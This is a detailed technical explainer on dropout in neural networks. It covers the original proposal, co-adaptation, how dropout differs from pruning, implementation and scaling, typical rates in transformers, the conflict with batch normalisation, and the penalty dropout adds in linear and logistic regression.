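# Dropout as a regulariser: how random masking works, what it improves, and why it does not compress a network

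## What dropout is and why it was introduced

Dropout is a method for training artificial neural networks. At each training step, it sets a random subset of the network's internal signals to zero, and the network produces its answer from the rest. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) proposed it in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a network to do well on its training examples and worse on new ones. Dropout is therefore a regulariser, which is something added to training that improves results on unseen data, usually while making the network fit the training data less closely. It does not make the network smaller or faster, because it zeroes signals temporarily and does not remove any part of the network.

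### The vocabulary of training

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers, each made of units. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a stored number called a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. One common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the unit's output for that input, called its activation. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units.

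Hinton and colleagues trained one network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The network has 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 800 units each, and 10 outputs (one per digit). Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, which gives 784 × 800 + 800 × 800 + 800 × 10 = 1,275,200 weights, excluding biases. For each image, the hidden layers produce only 1,600 activations. The network keeps its weights stored between images and computes new activations for each one.

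Training starts from small random weights. In each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, and a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the right answers. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each weight. Gradient descent uses the gradient to move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines an epoch as a full pass over the training set in which the network processes each example once. With batches of 100 images, an epoch on MNIST takes 600 steps. Hinton and colleagues ran 3,000 epochs, so their network processed every training image 3,000 times.

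A network with over a million weights and only 60,000 training images can easily overfit. Many different settings of the weights will fit the training set almost perfectly but give different predictions on new images. Almost all of them will do worse on new images than on the training set. In *Dropout* (2014), Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise. A limited training set contains patterns that occur by chance, and a flexible network learns them along with the real ones.

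### The 2012 proposal

The rule that Hinton and colleagues proposed fits in a sentence. On each presentation of each training case, omit each hidden unit with probability 0.5. To omit a unit is to set its activation to zero, so that the next layer receives nothing from it. If $h_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ and $p$ is the dropout rate (the probability that an activation becomes zero), then

$$m_j \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(1-p), \qquad \tilde{h}_j = m_j\,h_j .$$

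Here $m_j$ is 1 with probability $1-p$ and 0 otherwise, independently for every unit, and $\tilde{h}_j$ is what the next layer receives. The mask is the array of all the $m_j$. Srivastava and colleagues use $p$ for the probability of keeping a unit, so their $p$ is $1-p$ in the notation used here.

Dive into Deep Learning's *Dropout*, a textbook chapter, illustrates the rule with a layer of five hidden units in which the mask removes the second and the fifth. The next layer then depends only on the other three. The gradients for the two missing units are zero, so this training case contributes nothing to the updates of their weights. The case gets a new mask each time it is used. The MNIST network above has 1,600 hidden units, which gives 2<sup>1600</sup> possible masks, and in practice training never repeats one. Hinton and colleagues also interpret dropout as a computationally efficient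 way to average a vast number of networks that share their weights. Together with a limit on the size of each unit's incoming weights, dropout cut test errors on MNIST from a previous best of 160 to about 130.

### Co-adaptation

The title of the 2012 paper names co-adaptation as the problem dropout was meant to solve. A unit is co-adapted when it is useful only in the presence of particular other units. Hinton and colleagues argued that large networks overfit because training tunes their units to work well together on the training data, and these combinations work poorly on other data.

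An invented example with two hidden units shows how this can happen. Suppose a network should output 1 for a handwritten 7 and 0 for any other digit, and its output is the sum of the contributions from units A and B. Unit A responds to a horizontal stroke at the top of the image, which appears in both 7s and 5s. Suppose also that all the 5s in the training set came from one writer, whose pen left a smudge in the corner of the page. Training can correct A's mistake by making B respond to the smudge, with a negative outgoing weight that makes its contribution −1. On every training 5, A contributes 1 and B contributes −1, so the output is 0. The training loss is then zero, and gradient descent makes no further changes. But a 5 from another writer has no smudge, so B contributes 0 and the network classifies the digit as a 7. The network also misclassifies a smudged 7, because B's −1 brings the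 output down to 0.

With dropout applied to both units at a rate of 0.5, each training 5 is equally likely to get any of four masks. The output is 0 when both units are present or both are absent, 1 when only A is present, and −1 when only B is present. Half of the presentations therefore produce an error, and the average squared error on these images rises from zero to 0.5. The gradient lowers A's response to 5s when A appears alone, and shrinks B's contribution towards zero when B appears alone. A better version of A, which responded to a top stroke only when no curve lies beneath it, would make no error on a 5 under any mask. Dropout also causes errors on the 7s whenever A is missing, but for an unsmudged 7 that error is the same for either version of A. Over 3,000 epochs, each training 5 would appear with A alone about 750 times, which puts considerable pressure on A to change.

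Srivastava and colleagues expected units within a layer to keep learning different things under dropout. They considered whether a network might instead make many copies of each unit, so that one always survives, but thought this a poor solution because the copies would use up capacity that could carry something else. Repeating a message is a poor way to send it over a noisy line for the same reason.

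This explanation of why dropout works is a hypothesis, and there was little direct evidence for it in 2012. Hinton and colleagues visualised the features learned by the first layer of a small network, and found that they looked like simple pen strokes with dropout but were hard to interpret without it. They took this as confirmation, although how simple a feature looks does not measure how much one unit depends on another.

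Later mathematical work supports a related claim in small networks. Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, derived equations for the training of two-layer networks and found that dropout reduces harmful correlations between hidden units and the effect of noise in the labels. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) explains the intuition with a pair of units. Without dropout, both receive the same noise at every step, which reinforces an uninformative correlation between them. Dropout means that training sometimes updates only one of them. Correlation is not quite the dependence that the 2012 paper described, since two units can be correlated without either depending on the other.

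### The comparison with sexual reproduction

Hinton and colleagues ended their main text with an analogy from evolutionary biology, which Srivastava and colleagues later gave as a motivation for dropout. Most advanced organisms reproduce sexually, combining half the genes of one parent with half the genes of the other. This seems wasteful because it is likely to break up a set of genes that work well together, which an asexual parent could pass on intact.

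The 2012 paper drew on *A mixability theory for the role of sex in evolution*, by Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues. Their theory defines mixability as how well an allele (a variant of a gene) performs across many different combinations of other genes. Under sexual reproduction, selection favours alleles with high mixability over alleles that perform well in only one combination. In dropout, a hidden unit corresponds to the allele, and the random mask changes which other units are present with it.

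Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat (2020), in *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution*, tested a part of the theory that bears on generalisation. They simulated a population of 2,000 individuals with up to 20 genes, each in two variants. With 16 genes, the population sampled about 4.3% of the 65,536 possible combinations in a generation. When one variant was about 1% more mixable than its rival across all possible combinations, it spread more than its rival in 58% of trials, and larger advantages made this more likely. A variant's success in a small random sample of combinations therefore helped predict its success in untried ones. Dropout training also samples a tiny share of the possible masks.

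The analogy has a gap. Sex tests a gene with new partners, as dropout does a unit, but a trained network faces new inputs with all the partners present. Srivastava and colleagues offered another analogy that helps here, in which ten conspiracies of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one conspiracy of fifty. A large plot can succeed if conditions hold steady and there is time to rehearse, but it is fragile when conditions change. If each person does their part with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a plot that needs all fifty succeeds about 0.5% of the time. A plot of five succeeds 59% of the time, and at least one of ten such plots almost always does. On this view, a new input is a change of conditions, and a large set of interdependent units has more places to fail.

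That explanation is plausible, but it does not prove that trained networks behave this way. Dive into Deep Learning calls the genetic justification "certainly up for debate" but notes that dropout has lasted.

### Where the zeros are and how long they last

Compression means making a trained model smaller to store or reducing the computation needed to run it. Whether zeros can help depends first on whether they are in the weights or the activations. A zero weight removes one connection for every image, so the stored number could be deleted, whereas a zero activation turns off one unit for a single image. In the MNIST network, dropping a unit in the first hidden layer takes its 800 outgoing weights out of the calculation for that image, but all 800 stay in storage with their values unchanged and may well be used for the next image.

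Sparsity is the share of zeros in a set of numbers. In *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, a survey that draws on more than 300 papers, Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021) classify it by how long the zeros last. *Model sparsity* removes weights or whole units from the model, and the pattern of zeros then stays the same from one forward pass to the next. *Ephemeral sparsity* arises during the calculation for a single example and applies only to that example. The survey classes dropout as ephemeral, along with the zeros that ReLU produces, although ReLU's zeros depend on the input and not on chance.

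*Dropout*, the reference page for the widely used programming library PyTorch, describes the same behaviour, with the zeroed elements chosen independently on each forward call. Pruning, by contrast, removes weights or units permanently.

A variant called DropConnect zeroes randomly chosen weights during training, whereas dropout zeroes activations. Like dropout, it draws a new set each time, so it removes nothing permanently even though its zeros are in the weights.

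| | Zeros change from pass to pass | Zeros are permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **Units and their activations** | Dropout, ReLU | Pruning of whole units |
| **Individual weights** | DropConnect | Pruning of weights |

Papers do not always distinguish dropout from pruning. In *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026) use the term "dropout-induced pruning" because they leave dropout on after training to study how a network breaks down as it loses units. They evaluate each trained network under 100 separately drawn masks, but no mask is permanent and the network keeps all its weights.

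Permanent zeros can be scattered individually, with no pattern that hardware can rely on (unstructured sparsity), or they can fill whole blocks, rows, channels or layers, which a processor can skip together (structured sparsity). Hoefler and colleagues point out that after scattered weights are pruned, the model has to store the positions of the remaining weights. Pruning whole units leaves a smaller ordinary network. For instance, removing 400 of the 800 units in the first hidden layer of the MNIST network would reduce its weights from 1,275,200 to 641,600.

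Dropout at a rate of 0.5 also sets the outputs of about 400 units in that layer to zero for each training image, but it picks a different set each time and deletes none of them. Practitioners normally switch dropout off at test time, so the deployed network uses all 1,275,200 weights.

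## Applying dropout: placement, scaling and rate

A layer with dropout does one calculation during training and a simpler one at test time. Several common faults come from a mismatch between the two, so the order of the steps matters.

### The procedure

For a layer with dropout rate $p$, the steps are:

1. Compute the layer's activations as usual.
2. Draw a separate mask for each example in the batch, keeping each activation with probability $1-p$.
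3. Multiply each activation by its entry in the mask.
4. Divide the results by $1-p$. This step is called inverted scaling.
5. Finish the forward pass with these values and compute the loss.
6. In the backward pass, apply the same mask and the same division to the gradients.
7. For evaluation, skip steps 2 to 4 and pass the activations on unchanged.

In symbols, the forward pass from unit $j$ to unit $i$ in the next layer is

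$$\tilde{h}_j = \frac{m_j}{1-p}\,h_j, \qquad z_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\tilde{h}_j + b_i, \qquad h'_i = f(z_i),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight between the two units, $b_i$ the bias, $z_i$ the input to unit $i$ and $f$ its activation function. The factor $m_j/(1-p)$ has an average of 1, so the average of $\tilde{h}_j$ over many masks is $h_j$. If $L$ is the loss and $\delta_i = \partial L/\partial z_i$, the backward pass is

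$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = \delta_i\,\tilde{h}_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j} = \frac{m_j}{1-p}\sum_i w_{ij}\,\delta_i .$$

Both expressions are zero when $m_j = 0$. The program must store the mask until this point, because a fresh mask would give the gradient of a different network from the one that produced the loss. Srivastava and colleagues average the gradients over the batch, counting a zero for every example that did not use a given weight. At a rate of 0.5, a weight between two hidden layers that both have dropout gets a gradient from only about 25 examples in a batch of 100.

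### A worked example

Suppose a layer has activations (2, 1, 4, 3) and feeds one unit through weights (1, 3, 0.5, −1), with no bias. Without dropout, the unit's input is 2 + 3 + 2 − 3 = 4.

Hinton and colleagues left the surviving activations unscaled during training and instead halved every unit's outgoing weights at test time, when twice as many units are active. The table compares this method with inverted scaling at a rate of 0.5, using one mask and its opposite.

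| | Inverted scaling | Original method |
|---|---|---|
| Activations under mask (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 8, 0) | (0, 1, 4, 0) |
| Input to the next unit | 10 | 5 |
| Activations under mask (1, 0, 0, 1) | (4, 0, 0, 6) | (2, 0, 0, 3) |
| Input to the next unit | −2 | −1 |
| **Average input in training** | **4** | **2** |
| Weights at test time | (1, 3, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 1.5, 0.25, −0.5) |
| **Input at test time** | **4** | **2** |

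The average is the same over all 16 possible masks, which are equally likely at this rate. The masks form eight pairs of opposites, and each activation is kept by exactly one mask in each pair, so every pair has the same average.

In both methods, the average input in training equals the input at test time. The inputs differ by a factor of two between the methods, so weights trained with one method need that method's test procedure. Srivastava and colleagues describe the methods as equivalent if the learning rate and initial weights are scaled to match. Inverted scaling is more convenient because the trained network needs no adjustment, and it has become the usual choice.

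The agreement covers only the input to the next unit. If that unit is a ReLU, its average output over the 16 masks is 4.625 with inverted scaling, but its output at test time is 4. A single pass without masks therefore approximates the average over all masks. Srivastava and colleagues tested this approximation on MNIST by averaging the predictions of many randomly masked networks for each image. They needed about 50 networks to match the error of one unmasked pass, and adding more improved the result by less than one standard deviation.

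### Where the masks go

In a fully connected network, the mask is applied to a layer's activations, after the activation function. With ReLU, masking before the function gives the same result. But the logistic function turns an input of 0 into 0.5, so a unit masked before it would still output 0.5. Output units are not masked, because the loss is computed from all of them. Hinton and colleagues found that dropout in every hidden layer worked better than dropout in one. Masking 20% of the input pixels as well reduced their MNIST errors from about 130 to about 110.

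A convolutional layer slides small sets of weights, called filters, across an image. Because it reuses the same weights at every position, it has few weights for its size and overfits less. In 2012 Hinton and colleagues considered dropout "far less advantageous" in such layers, and in their largest image network they applied it only to the fully connected layers near the output. Two years later, Srivastava and colleagues found that dropout in convolutional layers helped on photographs of house numbers. Their network's error was 3.95% without dropout, 3.02% with dropout in the fully connected layers, and 2.55% with dropout throughout. The dropout rates were 0.1 for the pixels, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 for the three convolutional layers, and 0.5 for the fully connected ones. Their explanation is that noise from the lower layers keeps the fully connected layers above from overfitting.

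A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a set of activations, its state, from each step to the next. Applying a new mask to the state at every step would soon erase it, because at a dropout rate of 0.5 a value has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten steps. Practitioners therefore usually mask only the connections between layers, or draw one mask per sequence and reuse it at every step.

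The transformer, which underlies most current language models, offers more places for a mask. It represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of numbers. An attention sub-layer computes a weighted sum of information from different tokens, and a feed-forward sub-layer then applies a small fully connected network to each token separately. A residual connection adds each sub-layer's input to its output. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, applied dropout to the output of each sub-layer before that addition:

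$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(x + \mathrm{Dropout}(\mathrm{Sublayer}(x))\big).$$

"Attention Is All You Need" applies dropout to the output of each sub-layer before adding that output to the sub-layer's input $x$. Setting an entry of the output to zero removes what the sub-layer would have added to the corresponding entry of $x$, while $x$ itself still passes through the residual connection. The paper also applies dropout to the vectors that enter the first layer.

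Many later models also apply dropout to the attention weights. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) places this mask after the softmax, which makes the weights positive and sum to 1. Suppose a token has attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three others, and a mask with a rate of 0.1 removes the first weight. Rescaling raises the other two to 0.22 and 0.11, so the weights now sum to 0.33. They sum to 1 only on average over masks. The fixed mask that stops a language model from seeing later tokens is separate and stays on at test time.

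The fourth place is inside the feed-forward sub-layer, between its two sets of weights. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared dropout here with dropout on the attention weights, training language models of about 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on the same 3 billion tokens. A rate of 0.1 on the attention weights stopped the loss on held-out text from rising, but did little for scores on other tasks. In the feed-forward sub-layers, rates of 0.1 and 0.3 clearly improved both the loss and the scores, while 0.5 was too high.

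A single figure for a transformer's dropout rate can therefore be ambiguous. The translation models in *How Suitable Are Subword Segmentation Strategies for Translating Non-Concatenative Morphology?* (2021) use 0.1 at all four sites. *Mixture of Attention Heads* (2022) lists separate rates for general, attention and feed-forward dropout, which are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 for English–German translation and 0.1, 0 and 0 for a model trained on Wikipedia text.

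### How rates have changed

| Network | Dropout rate |
|---|---|
| Fully connected networks, 2012 | 0.5 for hidden units, 0.2 for inputs |
| Transformer, base model, 2017 | 0.1 |
| Transformer, big model, English–German | 0.3 |
| Transformer, big model, English–French | 0.1 |
| BERT, GPT-2 and T5, 2018–2020 | 0.1 |
| LLaMA, 2023 | None reported |

Hinton and colleagues found that almost all the dropout rates they tried helped, although extreme ones tended to do worse. Similarly, in the 2014 experiments on MNIST, the test error of a network with three hidden layers of 2,048 units was nearly flat for rates between 0.2 and 0.6. Higher rates left too few active units, and both training and test error rose. Srivastava and colleagues suggest widening the layer to make up for the lost units. If $n$ units are best without dropout, they recommend at least $n/(1-p)$ at a dropout rate of $p$. At a rate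 of 0.5, a layer of 800 units would grow to at least 1,600.

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, describe a steady fall in the rates used for language since then. They give 0.3 for the original transformer, which is misleading. Vaswani and colleagues used 0.1 for their base model, which had 65 million parameters. They used 0.3 for the big model, which had 213 million, when they trained it on 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs, but 0.1 when they trained it on 36 million English–French pairs. The higher rate was used for the larger model on the smaller dataset, the combination most likely to overfit.

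"Attention Is All You Need" tested the base Transformer at three dropout rates on English–German translation. The model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 24.6 without dropout, 25.8 at a rate of 0.1 and 25.5 at 0.2.

Liu and colleagues report a dropout rate of 0.1 for three later language models, Google's BERT and T5 and OpenAI's GPT-2. *Semantic similarity estimation for domain specific data using BERT and other techniques* (2025) gives the same rate for BERT, which it says was trained for about 40 epochs. The BERT-style models in *Not all layers are equally as important* (2023) also used 0.1, on both hidden activations and attention weights.

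Liu and colleagues found no report of dropout for Meta's LLaMA. This does not prove that the model was trained without dropout, but it fits their explanation that large language models now usually see each training example once and so have little chance to overfit.

These figures are starting points for a search on held-out data. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* suggests a rate of 0.1 for large datasets and 0.3 for smaller ones. The best rate also depends on factors such as label noise. Some schedules apply dropout only early in training.

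### The weight cap and the learning rate

Hinton and colleagues combined dropout with two other changes to training, and anyone who copies their rate of 0.5 should know about both.

The first was a cap on the length of each hidden unit's vector of incoming weights, now known as a max-norm constraint. After every update, if the sum of a unit's squared incoming weights exceeds a limit, the program shrinks them all by the same factor to meet it. The best limit on MNIST was 15. A unit with the incoming weights (3, 4) has a squared length of 25, so the cap would multiply both by $\sqrt{15/25} \approx 0.77$, giving about (2.3, 3.1). Srivastava and colleagues state the limit as a length, typically 3 to 4, which is consistent with a squared length of 15 because $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$.

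The second change was a very high learning rate that decayed over time. Dropout makes gradients noisy, and many of them cancel out, so the 2014 paper recommends 10 to 100 times the learning rate that suits the same network without dropout. It also recommends high momentum, meaning that each update includes a large fraction (0.95 to 0.99) of the previous one. The cap on the weights makes these settings safe, because the weights cannot exceed it however large the step.

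On MNIST, the learning rate started at 10.0 and shrank by a factor of 0.998 each epoch, reaching about 0.025 after 3,000 epochs. The value of 10.0 does not carry over directly to many optimisers, because Hinton and colleagues also multiplied each gradient by one minus the momentum. Without that factor, the equivalent learning rate would start at 5 and fall to about 0.04 by epoch 500.

The cap on weight size improves results even without dropout, so a fair test of dropout should use the cap in both networks or in neither. Srivastava and colleagues compared regularisers on MNIST with the same architecture. Without dropout, the error was 1.62% with L2, a standard penalty on large weights, and 1.35% with the cap. Adding dropout reduced these errors to 1.25% and 1.05%.

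Neither change suits fine-tuning, which continues training a network that has already learned something useful. Srivastava and colleagues found that high learning rates wiped out what the network had learned, and that dropout helped once they lowered the rate. Vaswani and colleagues do not list a cap among the regularisers they used for the transformer.

### Common faults

If dropout stays on during evaluation, the same input gives different outputs each time, and scores are usually worse. Running the same batch twice is enough to detect this. In PyTorch, a model's `eval()` method switches dropout off and `train()` switches it back on. Forgetting to call `train()` after a validation run means that training continues without dropout, and overfitting returns. Programs normally record the training loss with masks on, so it can exceed the validation loss without any fault.

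If the program never rescales, outputs are repeatable but too large. At a rate of 0.5, each layer's input at test time is on average twice what it was in training. In a ReLU network without biases, three such layers make the outputs eight times too large. The highest output stays the highest, so accuracy may look normal while the predicted probabilities move far too close to 0 or 1 and the loss rises. Using both scaling methods at once makes the inputs too small.

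It is also easy to confuse the dropout rate with the keep probability, because papers use $p$ for both. Gao and colleagues call $p$ the dropout rate but print the mask as Bernoulli($p$), although the average they state requires Bernoulli($1-p$). Code that followed the printed formula with $p = 0.1$ would drop 90% of the activations. The two formulas are identical at $p = 0.5$, so a test at that rate cannot reveal the error.

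Passing a vector of 10,000 ones through a dropout layer with a rate of 0.1 reveals both of these faults. In training mode, about 1,000 entries should be 0 and the rest 1.11, with a mean close to 1. In evaluation mode, every entry should be exactly 1.

An unsuitable rate carried over from a different data regime is harder to spot than a coding error, because the code is correct. A rate that is too high leads to poor performance on the training data even with dropout off, while one that is too low lets the gap between training and validation results grow. The right setting for the same model can change between pretraining and fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues got their best pretrained models without dropout, but switched it on when fine-tuning them for several epochs on smaller datasets.

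### Dropout before batch normalisation

Dropout with inverted scaling preserves an activation's mean but increases its variance. If the activation has mean 0 and variance $v$, dropout at rate $p$ raises the variance to $v/(1-p)$, so a rate of 0.5 doubles it.

This can destabilise a deep network from the first training step. He initialisation, a standard way to choose starting weights for ReLU networks, keeps the variance steady from layer to layer when there is no dropout. With dropout at 0.5, the variance doubles at each layer, so it grows about a millionfold over 20 layers. *Adjusting for Dropout Variance in Batch Normalization and Weight Initialization* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) included the dropout rate in the formula for the starting weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this reduced a convolutional network's error from 10.54% to 9.51% with one optimiser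 and from 24.65% to 7.41% with another.

Batch normalisation controls the variance during training but creates a different problem at test time. It subtracts the current batch's mean from each unit's input and divides by the batch's standard deviation. At test time, it instead uses running averages of the mean and variance from training. If dropout comes before batch normalisation, the running variance includes extra variance from the masks, which are not applied at test time.

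Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift*, worked out the size of the mismatch. For an activation with mean $c$ and variance $v$ that goes straight from dropout to batch normalisation,

$$\frac{\text{variance at test time}}{\text{variance in training}} = \frac{v}{\dfrac{c^2+v}{1-p}-c^2}.$$

At a rate of 0.5, the ratio is 1/2 when the mean is zero and 1/3 when $c^2 = v$. If a layer of weights comes between the two, the ratio becomes

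$$\frac{v+B}{\dfrac{c^2+v}{1-p}-c^2+B}, \qquad B = \rho v\,(d\cos^2\theta - 1),$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs, $\rho$ the correlation between them, and $\theta$ the angle between the weight vector and a vector of ones. When the inputs are positively correlated, $B$ grows with the width of the layer and brings the ratio closer to 1. The measured value of $d\cos^2\theta$ was about 44 to 53 in Wide ResNet, an unusually wide network, and below 4 in two narrower ones, PreResNet and DenseNet.

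The errors of four networks on CIFAR-100 follow the same pattern. All dropout rates in the table are 0.5. "Corrected" means Li and colleagues recomputed the running averages by passing the training data through the trained network with dropout off, without changing any weights.

| Error (%) | No dropout | Dropout directly before | Corrected | Convolution in between | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
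| PreResNet | 23.73 | 32.45 | 26.57 | 25.50 | 25.20 |
| DenseNet | 22.58 | 31.45 | 26.98 | 25.00 | 23.92 |
| ResNeXt | 17.78 | 19.04 | 18.24 | 19.33 | 19.09 |
| Wide ResNet | 19.17 | 21.08 | 20.70 | 19.48 | 19.15 |

The correction helped in every case, but only Wide ResNet's error returned to its level without dropout. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who had proposed the same correction earlier, had better results at lower dropout rates. At a rate of 0.3, the correction reduced the CIFAR-100 error of a DenseNet trained without data augmentation from 23.91% to 22.48%.

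Comparing accuracy on the training data in training and evaluation modes can reveal the fault. Switching dropout off should normally raise accuracy, but in the affected networks it fell sharply, even with the same weights and images.

The simplest remedy is to put dropout after the last batch normalisation layer. Li and colleagues did this at a rate of 0.2 in three large networks for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and each network's error fell by about 0.2 percentage points. Transformers mostly avoid the problem because they use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and variance from each token's vector and stores no averages from training.

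## Working out what dropout does to the training objective

Dropout uses a new mask at each training step, so over many steps gradient descent lowers the average loss over all masks instead of the loss of a single network. That average is a different function of the weights and has its minimum in a different place. In simple models, a few lines of algebra show that it exactly equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty.

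### Linear regression

A linear regression predicts a number $y$ with a weighted sum of inputs, $\hat{y} = \sum_j w_j x_j$. With dropout on the inputs and inverted scaling, the prediction under a mask $m$ is

$$\hat{y}_m = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{1-p}\,w_j x_j .$$

Inverted scaling keeps the mean of $\hat{y}_m$ over masks equal to the ordinary prediction $\hat{y}$. The variance of $m_j$ is $p(1-p)$, and dividing $m_j$ by $1-p$ divides its variance by $(1-p)^2$, which leaves $p/(1-p)$. Because the mask entries are independent, the variances of the terms add up:

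$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y}_m) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2 .$$

The average squared distance between a random quantity and a fixed number is the squared distance from its mean plus its variance. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat{y}_m)^2\big] = (y-\hat{y})^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary squared error and the second is the penalty. The result is exact, and it also holds for a hidden layer that feeds a linear output, with activations in place of inputs. In the earlier example of the smudged 5s, units A and B contributed 1 and −1, so the penalty at a dropout rate of 0.5 is 2. The average error there was 0.5 because the example did not scale the surviving units, whereas inverted scaling doubles their contributions.

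The dropout penalty is similar to L2, which adds a multiple of $\sum_j w_j^2$ to the loss, except that it multiplies each squared weight by its squared input. Suppose one input changes from metres to centimetres. Its values become 100 times larger, and a weight 100 times smaller gives the same predictions. With that weight, the dropout penalty is unchanged, whereas the L2 penalty on the weight falls by a factor of 10,000. Dropout on a linear regression is therefore equivalent to L2 after rescaling every input to the same overall size. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) shows that adding Gaussian noise of fixed variance to the inputs gives plain L2.

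The factor $p/(1-p)$ rises with the dropout rate, from 0.11 at a rate of 0.1 to 0.25 at 0.2, 1 at 0.5 and 4 at 0.8. *A Bayesian Encourages Dropout* (Maeda, 2014) cites an earlier analysis by Baldi and Sadowski in which dropout regularises most strongly at a rate of 0.5. This is consistent with the formula if the kept inputs are not rescaled, because the variance is then $p(1-p)\sum_j w_j^2x_j^2$, which peaks at 0.5 for fixed weights.

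### An example with two identical inputs

If the only training example has inputs (1, 1) and target 1, any two weights that sum to 1 fit it exactly. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the four possible masks are equally likely. The table lists the prediction under each mask.

| Weights | Both kept | Only first | Only second | Neither | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 5 |
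| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The first three pairs have no ordinary error, so their averages of 5, 1 and 0.5 consist entirely of the penalty. The pair (2, −1) has the highest penalty of the three. Its first input overshoots the target by 1 and its second cancels the excess, which is a simple example of co-adaptation.

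However, the penalty contains no term that multiplies $w_1$ by $w_2$, so the weights (2, 1), which do not correct each other, also have a penalty of 5. In linear regression, dropout discourages co-adaptation only by penalising the large weights that co-adaptation needs.

The whole objective is $(1-w_1-w_2)^2 + w_1^2 + w_2^2$. Setting its two derivatives to zero gives $w_1 = w_2 = 1-w_1-w_2$, so the minimum is at (1/3, 1/3). The trained model predicts 2/3 at test time, although it could have predicted 1. This shrinkage raises the squared error from 0 to 1/9 but lowers the penalty from 1/2 to 2/9.

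The shrinkage decreases as the number of inputs grows. With $K$ identical inputs and a rate of 0.5, the best prediction is $K/(K+1)$, so the bias at $K = 500$ is 0.2%. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, derive the formula for any rate and describe the bias as negligible in large networks.

Copying an input also lowers the penalty. If $K$ identical inputs contribute equally and fit the target exactly, the penalty at a rate of 0.5 is only $1/K$. The copies in this example already exist, so they use up no capacity, whereas Srivastava and colleagues expected networks to avoid making copies because doing so would use up capacity.

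### Logistic regression and rare features

Logistic regression predicts the probability $\pi$ that a label $y$ is 1 rather than 0 by applying the logistic function to a weighted sum $z$. Its loss is $\log(1+e^z) - yz$. Masks leave the average of $yz$ unchanged because $yz$ is linear in $z$. But $\log(1+e^z)$ curves upwards, so random variation in $z$ raises its average. This increase is the penalty, and it does not depend on the label.

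Wager and colleagues approximate the rise by half the curvature times the variance of $z$. The curvature is $\pi(1-\pi)$, and the variance follows from the calculation for linear regression. Over a training set of examples $i$,

$$R(w) \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i\sum_j \pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,x_{ij}^2\,w_j^2 .$$

The penalty on a large weight is small if its input is usually zero or if the model is confident whenever the input is present. Confidence shrinks the penalty through the factor $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5 but only 0.0475 for a prediction of 0.95.

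Suppose a spam filter learns from 1,000 messages. One word appears in 40 of them, and the filter gives each of those 40 a 95% probability of being spam. Another word appears in every message, and $\pi(1-\pi)$ averages 0.2 over all 1,000. If both words have an input value of 1 and the same weight, summing $\pi(1-\pi)$ over the messages that contain each word gives 1.9 for the rare word and 200 for the common one. L2 would penalise the two weights equally.

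The formula also has a statistical interpretation. The Fisher information measures how precisely data determine a parameter. For weight $w_j$, an estimate per example is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,x_{ij}^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R(w) \approx \frac{n}{2}\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j I_j\,w_j^2 .$$

This is an L2 penalty applied after dividing each input by $\sqrt{I_j}$. The estimate $I_j$ matches the true Fisher information only near the best weights, and it changes during training as the predictions change.

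To test dropout's preference for rare features, Wager and colleagues simulated data with 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. They normalised the features so that dropout would not gain an advantage just by rescaling them, and they tuned both dropout and L2. With 75 training examples, dropout classified 73% of test cases correctly when at least one useful feature was active, compared with 66% for L2. Over all test cases, the figures were 55% and 53%, since many cases contained no useful signal.

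According to their paper, a rare and useful feature benefits from dropout only if it is "positively co-adapted" with others, so that together they produce a confident prediction whenever it is active. This complicates the original explanation of dropout, because it means that in logistic regression, dropout discourages features that cancel each other but can favour features that reinforce each other.

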